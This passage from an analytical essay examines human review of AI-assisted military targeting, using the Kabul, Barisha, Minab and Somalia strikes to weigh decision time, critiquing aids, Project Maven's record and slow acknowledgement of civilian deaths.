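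Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, or a month's work for 26 analysts on eight-hour days. That is the upper limit, because the army would not have needed to check people it did not intend to strike. Ten minutes may not be enough to discover that a phone has passed to someone else.

### Eight hours over Kabul

The US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows that people can fail to check even when they have plenty of time. Three days earlier, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Staff had intelligence that another attack was coming and that a white Toyota Corolla might be involved, and they followed such a car for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and was carrying water containers, which the people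 watching mistook for explosives. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

Nothing in the published findings suggests that software proposed the target, so this strike is an example of human-first planning without a critic. Each new observation seemed to fit the first suspicion. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that it resulted from execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He found no violation of the law of war. He also found that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though he stressed that a viewer would have had to be looking for the child to notice.

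The staff faced a deadline, or had good reason to think they did, because if the car had held a bomb, waiting could have led to many deaths at the airport. But the deadline applied only to the last few minutes, and the staff could have challenged the suspicion at any time since the morning.

Said's recommendations included adding a red team to the strike cell, a group whose job is to question the case for a strike. This critiquing aid, made up of people, would add little delay because the red team would work at the same time as the observers, and the strike would wait only if the team raised an objection that someone had to resolve. The team could have asked what else the containers might hold, or who lived in the house where the car stopped, though nobody can say whether the answers would have come in time.

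The Kabul strike weakens one argument for letting people judge first. Forming a view without a machine protects officers from the machine's mistakes but not from their own. The staff made an independent judgement and kept it for eight hours, but they lacked the second half of the critiquing design, someone or something to look for faults in that judgement.

### A passing vehicle at Barisha

Time was much shorter in a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most American sensors were watching it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle about 300 metres from the compound that human observers had missed, and that the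 ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on three farm workers driving home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

The software correctly detected a vehicle on the road. In the terms of the sensor-to-shooter experiment, Maven supplied information and a person decided what it meant. If the vehicle had carried fighters, the detection could have saved the raiding force. Shabibi does not say how much time passed between the detection and the order, but with soldiers so close, the commander may have felt there were only moments to decide.

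The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results, so there is no official account of what the commander knew or whether anyone questioned the order.

It would hardly have been possible to write out a plan at that moment and wait for a critic. But the staff knew before the raid that the compound was near a village and could expect traffic, so they could have decided then how crews should tell a farmer's van from a threat and what crews should do if they weren't sure. A critic could have tested that rule without time pressure.

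Better detection can also make the shortage of time worse. If the observers had missed the vehicle, the commander would have had one fewer decision to make during the raid. A tool that finds more objects gives people more to judge, and in an operation like this the extra judgements come when they are busiest.

### Years to check a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead, and Iranian state media 182.

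The school building stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base. Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that a wall separating the two had appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. The school had a website and was active on social media. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a note about them. The note never reached the people who kept the target records, partly because their computer systems did not exchange data, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report.

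The staff therefore had about seven years to act on the warning. A school building cannot move, and the United States and Israel chose when the war would start. Someone could have updated the file during those years, though commanders may have had good reasons to hit many targets at once on the first morning, above all to prevent Iran from firing back.

Investigators' findings so far mostly concern the data. A preliminary inquiry held the United States responsible for a strike on a school in Iran. According to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, officials examined whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the mistake and thought it unlikely. Schwartz reports in *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* that investigators did not yet understand how the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated information had reached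 Central Command, or why nobody had verified it before the strike. Independent investigators gave Central Command their findings in April. An official told Egypt Independent that the later delay occurred because the failures went back years and involved several layers, which required further investigation.

By late November the Pentagon had not published the findings. Central Command declined to comment while the investigation was open. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in March that US forces never target civilians. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in a letter whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target.

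AI's role in the deadly strike on a school in Iran is still disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people, while O'Connor writes that press reports based on US officials mention outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. These explanations could all be true. Software that ranks targets from an outdated record will repeat its mistakes, and people may question the result less because it comes from a modern system. Only the full findings could settle how much that contributed.

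Changing who goes first would probably not have saved the school. An officer who planned the strike alone from the same record would also have seen a naval building. As Semafor points out, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones. The fault was not visible in the plan, so someone could have studied the target file for an hour and still approved it.

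A critic with other sources might have helped by comparing recent images with those in the file, noticing the new wall and separate entrance, or searching for the school's name at that address. Experts cited by Semafor say AI can compare satellite images in fine detail, but it is unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison for Minab. For a fixed target, the check could run months before a war and again whenever new images arrive, so it would not add to the time between decision and strike.

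Someone would also have to read the warnings. Schwartz writes that Central Command had only one staff member for reducing civilian casualties when the war began, after the Pentagon cut back an office that Congress had created in 2022. If that person had reviewed the first day's thousand targets alone within that day, each would have received less than a minute and a half. Other staff also vet targets, and much of this work takes place before a war, so the figure only illustrates how little specialist checking was available.

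### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

The investigations above each concern a single strike, but Shabibi's article also compares a whole campaign before and after the military introduced Maven. The software reached a base in Somalia in December 2017, where American special forces and drones were fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab. Airwars, which collects local reports of civilian harm, counted the alleged US strikes in the two years before that date and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The deaths per strike and the ratios in the table are calculated from them.

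| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the higher number of strikes. At the earlier death rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

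The higher toll per strike is the more interesting change because it could mean that people were checking less well, but the evidence for it is weaker. One strike in seven is about 9 of the 64, and one in five is about 31 of the 153. If the true rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about a quarter of the time.

Other things changed at the same time. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities in March 2017, which reportedly removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Lower-ranking commanders could then approve strikes, and the military used more contractors. General Thomas Waldhauser, who headed US Africa Command, said the looser rules let his forces attack targets faster. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* quotes a man who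 had worked on strikes in both Afghanistan and Africa. Strikes in Afghanistan normally had to meet five conditions, such as the absence of civilians, while strikes in Africa had to meet fewer. He remembered "almost no quality control" on vetting.

The rules were loosened nine months before Maven arrived, so the looser rules already applied for more than a third of the "before" period, which makes the comparison harder to interpret in either direction. Maven also wasn't in constant use during the "after" period. According to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, but later found that it could sometimes help them by detecting people and vehicles. Which strikes it contributed to is still secret.

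The count of deaths is also uncertain. Hiiraan Online discusses how hard it is to tell American strikes in Somalia from those of other forces. Researchers who include doubtful cases may blame the United States for someone else's attack, but excluding them may miss covert American strikes. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US forces have killed between 91 and 167 civilians in the campaign since 2007. The four years in the comparison alone add up to at least 104, which is above the lower estimate, so the two counts must use different criteria or versions of the data.

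The US military acknowledges far fewer deaths and has confirmed five in the whole campaign. The Intercept's article contains no Pentagon reply to the Maven comparison. Palantir responded that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war and better prepares the military to win in a "responsible, precise" way.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion but don't show that Maven increased harm, and the article acknowledges that other factors contributed. The figures are consistent with looser rules and faster targeting leading to more strikes, with Maven contributing an unknown share. An aid can increase civilian deaths without making any individual decision worse if it leads to more decisions with the same error rate.

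### Approval and control

Anna Mysyshyn spoke about decision times in Ukraine at a September 2026 hearing on military AI held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives. Oliverio quotes her as saying that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". In her view, the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

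These are different problems, and a rule that every officer must spend two minutes on each target would have helped, at most, in Gaza. There, if Abraham's sources are right, Lavender's reviewers gave themselves too little time to use whatever information they had. The staff handling the Kabul strike had enough time, but nobody was assigned to challenge the case for it. The staff also had enough time for Minab, but they never saw the note that contained the relevant information.

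Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the commission that a compressed kill chain makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask how a system fails in a particular environment and whether investigators can audit its decisions. He said that statistical models can give very different outputs after small changes in the input, and that it can be hard to reconstruct why a model produced a recommendation.

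A critiquing aid would make part of that audit easier, because it would put the officer's plan, the criticism and the officer's response on record before the strike. With a recommending aid, the record may consist of the machine's proposal and a click. The force could still log how long officers looked at proposals, which sources they opened and how many proposals they rejected. If officers accept every one of several hundred proposals, either the aid is excellent or they aren't checking it, and the force could find out which by planting errors in some proposals.

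The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that the weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum time for that judgment, and it covers weapons, whereas Maven and Lavender help people decide what to attack.

Military leaders answer that speed and good judgement go together. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools help leaders "cut through the noise and make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". His deputy director of operations, Brigadier General John Cogbill, called shorter kill chains "universally good", according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. The same article reports that a targeting cell using Maven can go from detection to strike in minutes, which used to take hours.

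The argument for striking quickly is sound. Information goes out of date, and a strike soon after the last identification leaves less time for a bus to arrive or for the target to leave. In Gaza, the army bombed houses after the targeted man had gone. A faster strike, or at least a fresh check just before it, could have prevented that harm. Software can also bring together intelligence from separate systems, a step that failed at Minab. A contributor to Lawfare argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm, but needs an institutional commitment to using them. The contributor also warns that AI lets bad data produce bad results at unprecedented speed and scale.

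Cogbill's "universally" includes time taken from the last check, but the argument doesn't extend that far, and laboratory experiments found more overreliance at that check under pressure. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on each target. He thinks leaders have mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for military success. O'Connor also cites the news site Axios, whose sources said that by July Cooper himself had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. If so, the supply of targets was limited, and the force could have spread the same strikes on buildings and other fixed targets over more days. That would have lost some of the shock of the first attack, and mobile launchers would still have needed a quick response.

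Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, says that in his experience civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that an AI system that copies current tasks can speed up that kind of error. He told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them. A program that challenges assumptions would be a critic, and at Minab it would have had to challenge the official record.

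### Errors that surface months later

Lewis thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Such checks have been slow. US commanders first called the Kabul strike a success and admitted the mistake 19 days later, after journalists had identified the driver.

In February 2024 American aircraft struck targets in Iraq. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to find them. Airwars calls this the first time the US military publicly linked AI to individual strikes. According to local reports, up to three civilians died. The military first acknowledged probable civilian deaths in a report in late 2024, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. In July 2025 it confirmed one death, that of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's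 *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) reports that he is the first civilian known to have died in strikes that the military acknowledged carrying out with the help of AI.

Larger death tolls can take as long to acknowledge. The Pentagon accepted only in August 2026 that two strikes in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, writes that the military has still not accounted for dozens of other victims from 2025. The published accounts of the Yemen report do not tie the two strikes to AI, but a force that takes a year to recognise its errors can't tell during a campaign whether quicker reviews are causing more of them.

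These delays make it nearly impossible to measure residual error. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Investigators have not examined most of those strikes, and few outsiders can do so in wartime Iran, so the tiny fault rate found by dividing the few publicly known errors by 13,500 would be unreliable. Hardly any strikes took place without the software, so there is also no comparison group.

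The public record is also skewed towards failures, because journalists and inspectors study strikes that went wrong. When an officer takes an extra minute and rightly rejects a target, there is no record outside the military. Targets that escape during a slow review are just as hard for outsiders to see. Military forces could count both if they recorded how long each review took, which proposals officers rejected and which targets were lost during checks, then compared these records with what investigators later found on the ground. According to the commentary on the Iran war, no US rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account, even after a strike that gravely harms civilians.
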